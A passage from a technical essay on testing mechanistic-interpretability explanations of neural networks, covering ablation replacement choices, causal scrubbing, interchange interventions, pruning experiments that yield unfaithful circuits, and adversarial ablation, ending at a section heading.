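Circuit membership also depends on what replaces a removed unit. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every prompt, replacing that activation with its average changes nothing, so Gao and colleagues' method would drop the neuron even if setting it to zero would ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues consider avoiding this choice an advantage of removing weights. But a mask of zero also sets the part's contribution to zero, so a part that writes the same useful amount on every input would count as important on all of them.

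### Two parts that cancel

The rules' results differ most clearly when two parts have opposite effects. Suppose part A adds 4 to an output score, part B subtracts 4, and everything else adds 2. The score is then 2. Removing both parts leaves it at 2, but removing only A gives −2 and removing only B gives 6.

Parts A and B are both active, so the first rule counts both as used. Their attributions are +4 and −4, so ranking by absolute size also keeps both, but grouping them gives a total of zero. Whether a circuit includes them depends on the search method. Deleting units one at a time makes A and B look essential, while a size penalty on a learned mask favors removing both, because their contributions cancel.

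Causal importance counts both as used. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the score is

$$2 + 4m_A - 4m_B.$$

If both importances were 0, each mask could take any value between 0 and 1, and the score could range from −2 to 6. With importances of 0.5, the score could still range from 0 to 4. It stays near 2 only when both importances are close to 1. If researchers used the importances themselves as masks, any two equal importances would give a score of exactly 2, and the test would not detect the problem.

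Counting both parts makes the explanation longer, but I think it is usually better. A and B probably cancel on some inputs and not on others, since the network would have little use for them if they always cancelled. For example, part A might promote the ending "-ed" after any verb, while part B suppresses it after irregular ones. An explanation that names neither part would not show that the network applied a rule and then overrode it.

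Trained models can contain pairs of contributions that nearly cancel. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and fitted a transcoder to its MLP. One latent is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code, yet its largest positive input weights come from token positions. Position affects this latent both directly and through attention. When the direct contribution rises by 1, the contribution through attention falls by about 0.99, so the two almost offset each other.

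The sum of the two position inputs is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30 percent of what the latent needs to become active. Attention supplies a signal that the surrounding text is code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop the latent from responding to them. Looking only at the largest weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the latent tracks position. Removing both position inputs would shift the latent's threshold somewhat, while removing only one would make the latent depend on position.

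### Strong responses that don't matter

For rank-one parts, Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish activation from causal importance. If $x$ is the vector that enters the matrix, the activation of part $c$ is

$$a_c = \|u_c\|\,(v_c \cdot x).$$

A part's activation on an input is the length of the vector that the part adds to the matrix's output. If the dot product of the read vector with the input is 3 and the write vector has length 2, the activation is 6. Causal importance, which a separate network learns to predict, is about how the part affects the model's final output.

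A part's activation and its importance often agree. One part in layer 2 responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has activations above 12 and an importance of 1 on the verbs "do" and the first "like". On the second "like", its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0.

But a large activation can also have no effect, because later steps may discard what the part writes. A ReLU can do this, as in the pentagon example. In an attention block, a part could add 5 to the score of every available token. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the attention weights would stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many such activations because of superposition.

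A rank-one part can't matter on an input where its activation is zero, because it contributes nothing there whatever its mask is. An inactive neuron or latent can matter, because the network's answer may depend on it staying inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents and that latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore involves latents that are inactive on that prompt. Their graphs leave out inactive latents by default, so the researchers found the relevant ones by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

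Causal importance can register this kind of suppression indirectly. Suppose a "can't answer" neuron receives 3 from one part because the input is a question and −5 from another because the name is familiar. Its output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 5) = 0.$$

Removing the second part would raise the output to 3 and could change the answer, so that part is important. The first part is not important, because the neuron would stay at zero without it. A list of active neurons would not show this interaction.

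A part's importance also depends on how much error one accepts. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that parts affect the output to varying degrees, but their importance predictor mostly sorts parts into two classes. They suggest predicting the level of accuracy at which each part becomes necessary. The same decomposition could then give either a short, rough account of an input or a longer, more accurate one.

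### Weights that help and weights that interfere

None of the four rules depends on whether a part's effect is useful. Turner and colleagues measure usefulness for "virtual weights", which describe how strongly one interpretable unit feeds another through the residual stream. In their model the units are input tokens, positions, transcoder latents and output tokens. With one virtual weight per connection, the 2.9 million original weights become about 331 million virtual ones.

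The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model has to predict "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This is probably interference, since the residual stream has only 256 dimensions.

The researchers score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. For a weight $w$ from a unit with activation $s$ to an output token with probability $p$, it is

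$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. A large weight can be ineffective if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already ruled out. If $s$ is always 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.5. A weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only about 0.0008. The "utions" weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

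Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The "utions" weight has negative helpfulness because it raises the score of a token that is always wrong, which can only take probability away from the right one. But in the example with a weight of 4, removing it would lower the loss by only about 0.0001 each time, so there is little training pressure to correct it.

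Across the whole model, the most effective virtual weights are overwhelmingly helpful. In the middle of the range, effectiveness can't separate helpful weights from harmful ones. Deleting the least effective 70 percent raises the loss by only about 0.01. But removing interference doesn't make the model simple. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half were helpful on average. About 2.4 percent of the weights would account for 90 percent of the total help, but that is still nearly 8 million, more weights than the original model has.

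The "utions" case is strong evidence that interference weights exist in trained transformers, because the connection runs directly from an input token to an output token and doesn't depend on the transcoder. But deleting one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights, which all the virtual weights share. The scores are also averages, and a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so we can't use them to determine whether the network used a weight on a particular input.

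A part's causal importance depends on the input, but not on whether the part helps the model. A part that reliably pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts as important if removing it would change the output. A faithful explanation should include such parts, because if we dropped them all, we would be describing a model that predicts text better than the one we set out to explain.

### Attention to the previous token

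The choice of units also affects which parts of the network count as used. In layer 1 of Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, head 1 places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, so an explanation in terms of heads would include it as the previous-token head. That explanation would omit the pair of rank-one parts that drives attention to recent tokens in several heads.

Rank-one parts can cut across heads. The query matrices of all six heads form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. A part of either matrix has a single read vector, but its write vector has a separate section for each head. Let $x_t$ be the vector that the attention block reads at position $t$. In head $h$, the score that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $t'$ is a sum over pairs of one query part $c$ and one key part $d$:

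$$Z^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,d} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\big((u^h_c)^\top R_{t-t'}\,u^h_d\big)\,(v_d \cdot x_{t'}).$$

The rotation matrix $R_{t-t'}$ depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model accounts for word order. The formula omits the division by $\sqrt{128}$ and the small remainders of the two matrices. Layer 1 has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, so each head's score is a sum of 720 terms.

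Suppose a query part has a value of 2 and a key part has a value of 3. If the middle factor at a distance of one token is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.2 to the second's. If the first head's factor at a distance of ten tokens is −0.1, the pair subtracts 0.6 from that head's score at that distance. One pair can favour recent tokens in several heads at once.

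Query part 316 and key part 329 behave like this. Their middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and in other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted query part 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Deleting any other query part in the layer had no distinguishable effect on average attention. On individual prompts, subtracting only this pair's term from the scores also destroyed attention to recent tokens.

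The second test matters because query part 316 contributes to more than one behaviour. It also pairs with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common function words. That pair is strongest at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Deleting the query part disrupts both behaviours, so this alone can't show which pair is responsible for attention to recent tokens.

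Query part 316 is important at 96.7 percent of token positions, and key part 329 at 99.8 percent, so we learn almost nothing about an input from knowing that the network used them on it. We learn more from knowing that the network used key part 119, which is important at only 16 percent of positions.

The heads still matter for what information the network moves. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the layer's heads read from and write to, and found about as much overlap as expected by chance. This weakly suggests that the heads attend to the same recent tokens but carry different information from them. A full explanation would have to describe these differences as well as the shared pair that controls where the heads attend.

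### Detecting "it is"

A more selective pair shows why activation and importance can differ in attention. Query part 308 responds strongly to copula verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", which link a subject to a description. Its activation is high at "is" in "the challenge is enormous", but its importance there is zero. It tends to be important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "it was announced that".

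This follows from the score formula, in which a query part affects attention only through products with key parts. If query part 308 has a value of 10 but the key parts it pairs with are zero at every earlier position, it contributes nothing to those scores. Key part 218 responds to the word "it", so its product with query part 308 is large only when a copula verb follows an "it" earlier in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pair an "it + copula verb" detector.

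The detector is fairly crude. It responds to both "it is raining" and "it is mine", although only the second "it" refers to anything. It can also link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Another key part, 485, responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it", so the roles of the two pairs overlap.

The detector sits mostly in one head, unlike attention to recent tokens. The pair's contribution is strong in head 3, small in head 5 and close to zero elsewhere. Naming head 3 would roughly locate the behaviour but leave out what triggers it. The evidence for the detector is interaction strengths and example sentences, which are weaker evidence than the ablations for query part 316. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't traced how later layers use the information.

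### Why an attribution graph is not yet an explanation

To follow a computation through several layers, Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs from their rank-one parts. In these graphs $a_c$ is simply $v_c \cdot x$, without the length of the write vector. The edge from an earlier part $b$ to a later part $c$ is

$$\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_b}\right)^{\!*} a_b\,g_b.$$

The star means the derivative ignores routes through any other part, so the edge measures only a direct effect. Multiplying by the causal importance $g_b$ removes edges from parts that respond strongly but don't matter. The graph uses two of the four rules, causal importance to choose the sources and attribution to measure their influence.

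An edge is a single number for one input, and different computations can produce the same number. Suppose two parts have activations $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and importances of 1. Whether the next step adds or multiplies them, each derivative is 1, so each edge is 1. But setting $a_1$ to zero leaves 1 if the step adds and 0 if it multiplies. So we can't tell from the edges whether the computation needed both parts or would have worked with just one.

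Derivatives can also greatly underestimate an effect. Suppose an attention head scores two tokens 10 and 0, so the first receives 99.995 percent of the attention. Slightly changing the first score would barely change its attention weight, so multiplying the score by the derivative gives an estimated effect of only about 0.0005. But setting that score to 0 would reduce the weight from nearly 1 to 0.5, about a thousand times the estimated effect. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this particular error because they freeze attention.

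Attribution can still be a better guide than activation. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, a latent's total influence in the graph predicted how ablating it would affect the model's output significantly better than its activation did. Total influence also did better than the latent's direct edges to the output, which leave out effects through other latents. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar check on attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, by removing one latent at a time from the original model and comparing the measured effects with the graph's predictions. The agreement was comparable to that in Ameisen and colleagues' tests. The comparison used correlations, so it shows that the graphs tend to rank effects correctly, but not that they predict the sizes of those effects.

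Bushnaq and colleagues contrast attribution graphs with computational graphs, which specify how to calculate each value from earlier ones. A faithful computational graph could produce the output by itself, including on inputs where the parts have different activations. An attribution graph records the strength of each influence but not the function that combines them, so calculating even the output it describes requires the original model.

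The attention formula is closer to a computational graph. On any input, it computes the score from what the query and key parts read at two positions, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights. So for the "it + copula verb" detector, we know how the readings combine to direct attention. We don't yet have an equally explicit account of how the MLPs and later attention blocks turn the information the detector moves into a prediction.

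## Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the network

Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the network still produces the behaviour. The remaining units still need an input from each removed unit, so researchers have to replace that unit's output with some number, and a circuit can pass or fail depending on which number they choose.

### What replaces a removed activation

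| Replacement | What the rest of the network receives |
|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, not even what the unit contributes on every input |
| Mean | The unit's average over some set of texts |
| Value from another input | The unit's activation on a random text, or on a matched prompt with a different answer |
| Optimised constant | The fixed value that does the least damage on average |

Setting the units outside the circuit to zero is simple but arbitrary, because many units are never close to zero in normal use. Setting each unit to its mean keeps the part of its contribution that is the same on every input and removes the part that varies. Resampling gives each unit the value it had on another input. The unit does sometimes take that value, but perhaps never alongside the other activations present.

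Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. If a head carries the name "John" to the end of a sentence, replacing its activation with one from a sentence about Alice deletes "John" and also inserts "Alice", an effect they call spoofing. The network may then confidently predict the wrong name, which raises the loss far more than being unsure would. Only the damage from the deletion reflects how much useful information the head carried.

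To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the activation with the constant that hurts least. If $M(x)$ is the network's output and $M(x; a)$ is its output with the unit fixed at $a$, that constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. No replacement that ignores the current input can do better. A randomly drawn value has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses for the constants it might be, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

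Li and Janson tried this on indirect object identification, a standard task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median attention head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33 percent as much as using the mean, and 18 percent as much as resampling. The extra damage from the other replacements must be spoofing, since the constant carries no more information about the input than they do. A large drop in performance after zeroing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was doing something important.

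Optimised constants are riskier for testing a whole circuit, because each removed connection adds a free parameter fitted to the task. If the right answer is "he" on nine prompts out of ten, constants that always favour "he" would make almost any circuit score well. Li and Janson report that their method finds smaller circuits with lower loss, but we would expect that from a search with more free parameters whether or not the circuits are faithful.

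### A connection that counts under one replacement only

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give a clear case where the choice of replacement changes the test's result. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head receives information directly from the input and uses only the position of each token from that information.

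If a connection carries only token positions, replacing its value with its value from another input doesn't change the output, because the positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore seems irrelevant. But replacing the value with zero removes the positions and makes the network fail, so under this test the same connection seems essential.

This had already caused a misleading result. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so its three search algorithms, which all relied on resampling, appeared not to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly. The researcher has to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task, and therefore whether the connection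 belongs to the circuit.

Matched prompts can hide steps in the same way. In Gao and colleagues' task about sets and strings, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. If a removed unit takes its value from the partner prompt, that value still carries the name, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the text. Replacing activations with their averages removes the name, which is one reason Gao and colleagues preferred averages.

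Miller and colleagues also retested a well-known circuit for indirect object identification. Its discoverers had replaced activations outside the circuit with averages and reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Resampling instead of averaging gave lower scores. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 percent when the test followed the circuit's description most closely.

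The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences across prompts before computing a percentage, or compute a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a perfect score of 100 percent. Computing the percentages first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. On the real circuit, the second method also gave substantially higher scores, and scores for individual prompts varied widely around the average.

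### Checks that researchers have added since 2024

Results still depend on the choice of replacement values, though newer work often reports how much. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains a small addition to a model so that a behaviour can run through fewer connections, then tests the resulting circuits using replacement values from matched prompts. When averages were used instead on a Python documentation completion task, a 512-connection circuit in Llama 3.2 3B got every answer wrong, while one of the same size in Llama 3.2 1B still got 92 percent right. Circuits in unmodified models were similarly fragile when Senthil Kumar removed a comparable share of their connections.

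Some of the disagreement comes from removing units one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when other heads are missing. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60 when the removed head's output was replaced with zeros and 0.75 when it was replaced with its mean, where chance is 0.5. The paper's own ranking, which takes other removals into account, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four replacements tested. A result that holds under several replacements is much more convincing than a high score under one, so *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports the effects of its chosen heads under three interventions.

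Another problem is that removing a large enough piece of any network will hurt it, so a common control is to compare a circuit with random sets of units of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 of its random sets. This control is easy to pass, because a unit that the network needs for every task will beat a random unit on any of them.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a better control by removing the circuit for a different task. They compared six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the scoring method described earlier, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared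 17 units, 14 of them entire MLPs.

Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few neurons recurred across examples. Those that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit. So we can learn little about the task from a collapse after removing a few MLPs, and a list of neurons that works on one example may not describe how the model handles the next.

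Researchers have also worked on making circuits more repeatable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate that varies with the sampled inputs and replacements. *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds image-classifier circuits that overlap by more than 95 percent between random seeds, although this agreement doesn't show that the circuits are correct.

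### Causal scrubbing

Removing units tests which ones matter, but explanations usually also say what each unit represents. Causal scrubbing tests both claims. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present it as a way to measure how well an interpretation accounts for a behaviour. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and states which part of the network corresponds to each node. For the circuit that closes a Python string, one node might stand for the kind of opening quote. The test then works as follows:

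1. Choose an input, such as a string that opens with a double quote.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each connection in the explanation, choose another input on which the explanation gives the connected node the same value. Here, this could be any other string that opens with a double quote. Use the activation from that input.
3. Do the same for everything that feeds into that activation, drawing new inputs each time, until reaching the tokens.
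4. For each connection that the explanation leaves out, use the value from a random input.
5. Average the loss over many inputs and compare it with the loss of the intact network.

If the explanation is right, these swaps should barely raise the loss. A substantial rise counts against the explanation. For example, suppose the explanation wrongly leaves out the attention pattern that finds the opening quote. A swap may then replace that pattern with one from a text where the quote was somewhere else, so the head reads the wrong token and the loss rises.

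Causal scrubbing gives each route through the network its own inputs, so it has to compute each route separately. In a 12-layer transformer, a signal can pass through or skip each of 24 blocks, which already gives $2^{24}$ routes, or about 17 million. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated explanations. The paper's own algorithm tests only whether connections matter, not what they represent.

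Comparing average losses can also miss a flaw in an explanation. In the bracket-counting circuit from earlier, a signal of 0.2 means two open brackets in a short text and 0.05 means two in a long one. Suppose half of the nested lists are short, half are long, and the model predicts `]]` only if the signal is above 0.1. It then closes the short lists correctly and the long ones incorrectly. An explanation in which the signal just means "nested" would allow swapping signals between short and long lists. These swaps change which lists the model gets wrong but not how many, so the average loss stays the same and causal scrubbing doesn't reject the explanation.

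### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention can catch this error. The test comes from causal abstraction, the formal theory of when an algorithm describes a network. Researchers copy some of the network's activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Suppose a network computes $(a+b) \times c$, and a researcher thinks that certain neurons hold the sum $a+b$:

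1. Run the network on a source input, $(4, 5, 6)$, and record the neurons' activations.
2. Run the network on a base input, $(1, 2, 3)$, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. The sum comes from the source and is 9, while $c$ comes from the base and is 3, so the algorithm gives 27.
4. Compare the network's output with 27, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

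An output of 27 supports the explanation. An output of 9, the normal answer for the base input, suggests that the network doesn't use these neurons on this input. An output of 54, the answer for the source, suggests that the neurons hold the product instead of the sum. If mismatches are common, either the algorithm is wrong or the researcher has picked the wrong neurons.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the swaps in causal scrubbing are interchange interventions in which both inputs agree on the value being swapped. Causal scrubbing therefore omits the swaps that should change the output, which the full test includes. In the bracket example, one such swap would copy the signal from a long nested list into a short one. The explanation predicts `]]`, but the network outputs `]`. This error doesn't cancel out if the researcher compares the outputs pair by pair.

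The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal abstraction as the strictest of these tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. Méloux and colleagues showed with their exclusive-or network that even causal abstraction can't always single out one explanation.

### Whether these tests are too strict

Causal scrubbing is more permissive, but Drori suspects that it is still too strict a standard for circuits in language models. Gao and colleagues' circuits don't fully meet it, partly for reasons that have little to do with whether the circuits are right.

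One problem is that explanations describe activations more coarsely than networks use them. A person might label a node "inside a list", but Gao and colleagues found nodes with separate values for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Some key entries grow steadily through the text, which makes heads favour recent tokens. Swapping two values with the same label can therefore harm performance even if the label is roughly correct. Gao and colleagues tried forcing every node in a circuit to take only two values, which often worked but gave noisy results.

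Another reason is interference. Suppose the units outside the circuit add a small amount $X$ to an output score, and $X$ varies between inputs with variance $s^2$ but has nothing to do with the task. Replacing $X$ with its mean gives an expected squared error of $s^2$. Replacing it with an independent draw $X'$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X' - X)^2\big] = 2s^2.$$

Resampling doubles the error even though the units outside the circuit contribute only noise, and in a deep network the extra noise also affects later layers. A modest rise in loss under causal scrubbing is therefore a poor reason to reject a circuit. But when an optimiser chooses the circuit, milder replacements constrain it less.

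### Circuits that the original model doesn't use

Drori cites earlier studies suggesting that learned masks can produce behaviour that the network never learned. In these studies, masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. The weights were untrained, so the masks must have supplied the computation.

A commenter on Drori's post objected that we can still learn a screw's purpose by looking at it, even though someone who searches enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw. This is a fair point about trained networks in general. But if a search is wide enough to find a working circuit in a random network, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

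To see whether pruning has this problem in trained models, Drori pruned two-layer weight-sparse transformers on three tasks:

| Task | Prompt | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matching | when leo ran to the beach, | he |
| Simplified indirect object identification | when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her |
| Question marks | why do you want that key | ? |

The names came from a list of ten, five male and five female. Drori followed Gao and colleagues' pruning method closely but set removed activations to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. The circuits looked interpretable. In one, a node detected whether the first name was male or female, then raised or lowered the score of "him".

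Drori then made the pronoun task nonsensical by changing the right answer to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model is unlikely to have learned this pattern in training, but pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time. This circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

The nonsense circuit is three times as large, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very small, and many published circuits are larger. The search has a lot of freedom for such a simple task. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and the circuit only has to sort ten names into two groups. The model does represent the gender of names, so pruning presumably connected this information to the wrong words.

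Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the model. In the full model, one head in the second layer attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, as one would expect, since the choice between "he" and "she" depends on the name. The pruned pronoun circuit uses the same head but contains none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the only value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average over all tokens contains little except the name. Someone who read this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, but this is an important part of what the model does.

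This error would also be easy to miss with some of the stricter tests. Every pronoun prompt has the name in second position, so a pattern borrowed from another pronoun prompt would probably still point to the name. Finding out that the pattern matters would require borrowing patterns from other kinds of text.

Some nodes changed their role when Drori removed the rest of the network:

| Node's location | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
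|---|---|---|
| First layer, indirect object task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Second-layer attention output, indirect object task | Tracks the gender of the first name | Doesn't depend on the first name at the final token |
| Second-layer MLP output, question task | Negative on questions | Doesn't distinguish questions from statements at the end of a sentence |

The change in the first-layer node may be fairly harmless. If its activation went from 2 on male names and 0 on female ones to 0 and −2, both values would have shifted by the same constant, leaving the difference between the two groups unchanged. The other two changes are more serious. Those nodes can't play the same role in the full model as in the circuit, because their activations in the full model don't contain the necessary information at the relevant token.

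### One hundred pruning runs

Drori's last experiment tested whether pruned circuits behave like the model on slightly different inputs. In the indirect object task, the correct pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could always answer correctly by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second.

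These rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. After "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model in this experiment was right on 89 percent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have been using the first name.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times, with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. They implemented the second rule, which the model doesn't use. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that did well, so the explanation a researcher got depended partly on the random seed.

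Nothing in the pruning data favoured the first rule, so this was arguably unfair. Including same-gender prompts would probably have fixed this particular error. But researchers usually don't know in advance which rules their prompts fail to distinguish, and one reason to extract a circuit is to find out which rule the model follows. All 77 circuits passed the standard test on the prompts used for pruning, so that test couldn't separate the good circuits from the bad.

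### How normalisation makes small circuits look better

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which also rescales the final vector before the output. Suppose this vector has one coordinate that favours the right answer, with a value of 1, and another with a value of 10 that is irrelevant. If normalisation divides by the vector's length, the useful coordinate becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.10.$$

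Now suppose that pruning removes most of the network and leaves only 0.1 in the useful coordinate and 0.2 in the other. The useful coordinate becomes

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.45.$$

The circuit supplies a tenth of the original signal, but the signal that reaches the output is more than four times as strong. At the original scale, it would be only 0.01. Drori found that vectors just before the final normalisation were smaller in pruned models, so normalisation scaled them up more.

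To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch, saved the numbers that each normalisation step divides by, and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. Drori considers this the right way to prune in principle, but it didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. Reusing the saved numbers improved results on same-gender prompts in the model from the 100-run experiment, which is 3,072 channels wide, but worsened them in a model 1,024 channels wide.

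Drori was surprised by this and suggests that the pruning settings may have happened to suit one model better than the other, since each model's 100 runs all shared the same settings. It seems more likely than not that freezing removes a real loophole, but a small circuit can clearly get the right answer in other ways.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, adapted the fix to vision transformers that classify images. Dividing by the saved scale made some values overflow, so Zhang divided by the larger of the saved and current scales. This stops normalisation from amplifying what remains after pruning.

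Zhang also trained each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, whereas Drori scored circuits against the correct answers, as did Gao and colleagues. A circuit scores higher against the correct answers if it fixes the model's mistakes, so a circuit with a perfect score on Drori's opposite-gender prompts would disagree with the full model about 11 percent of the time.

These choices affected comparisons between models. Zhang measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the limit on normalisation, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the original model's circuits, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for circuits from models that had lost 90 percent of their weights. Comparing the models without the limit would therefore have made the sparser models' circuits look better. With the limit, and at equal agreement, their circuits were slightly larger than the original's,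 at about 15.8 percent of all nodes compared with 15.0. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because Zhang removed weights from finished models instead of training sparse ones.

Zhang also tested circuits found with learned masks without running them alone. After deleting 70 percent of the network's weights in one step, Zhang restored only the deleted weights that lay inside the circuit for one image class. This undid 81 to 93 percent of the damage to the classes, depending on how Zhang had chosen the weights to delete. Restoring a similar number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 percent. This is strong evidence that the circuits contained weights the model depends on.

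### Pruning and sparse training

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed but leaves open whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. The experiments support this distinction. Even if a model had a small, clear circuit for pronouns, a search for the smallest set of nodes with a low loss could return something else.

The results also apply less directly to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, which replaced the values of removed nodes with averages instead of zeros. Drori thinks in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes, which would be surprising if pruning had created the mechanism.

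The claim that sparse models have smaller circuits most needs rechecking, because it relies on pruning to measure circuit size. Drori suggests choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then repeating the comparison. As a first attempt at such a measure, Drori removed nodes one at a time and checked whether the circuit contained the 20 that mattered most. Every circuit examined did badly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep the network's activations in their normal range. If so, a faithful circuit would have to include them unless there was a good reason to leave them out.

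## Testing against the worst choice of removed parts

All 77 successful circuits in Drori's last experiment passed a test that removes everything outside the circuit at once. The strict condition behind parameter decomposition also requires an explanation to hold when only some of the parts outside it are removed, in any combination. There are too many combinations to try, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging one, a method called adversarial ablation. It exposes large gaps in small explanations that give the right answer when run alone.

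### What complete and random removals miss

Suppose a network's score for "her" is 3 points higher than its score for "his", and an explanation classifies 100 parts as unimportant. Fifty of them each add 0.2 points to the score for "his", and the other 50 each subtract 0.2. Removing all 100 changes nothing because their effects cancel, but removing only the 50 that subtract would raise the score for "his" by 10 points and reverse the prediction.

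Random removal would almost never reveal this. If each mask is a random number between 0 and 1, the shift in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{100/12} \approx 0.58.$$

A shift of 3 is more than five standard deviations, so it would occur less than once in ten million random draws. Adding more parts widens the gap between the worst possible shift and the typical random shift, because the worst grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the typical shift grows only with the square root of that number.

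Gradients make the damaging combination easy to find. The score for "his" rises with the masks of the first 50 parts and falls with the masks of the others. One backward pass gives all 100 slopes, so a search can raise the first group of masks and lower the second without trying combinations one by one.

The same kind of search can detect circuits that benefit from normalisation. In the earlier example, pruning left only 0.1 in the useful coordinate, and normalisation scaled it up to 0.45. If a search restores removed parts that write 10 to the irrelevant coordinate, the useful coordinate falls to about 0.01 after normalisation.

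### Searching for the worst masks

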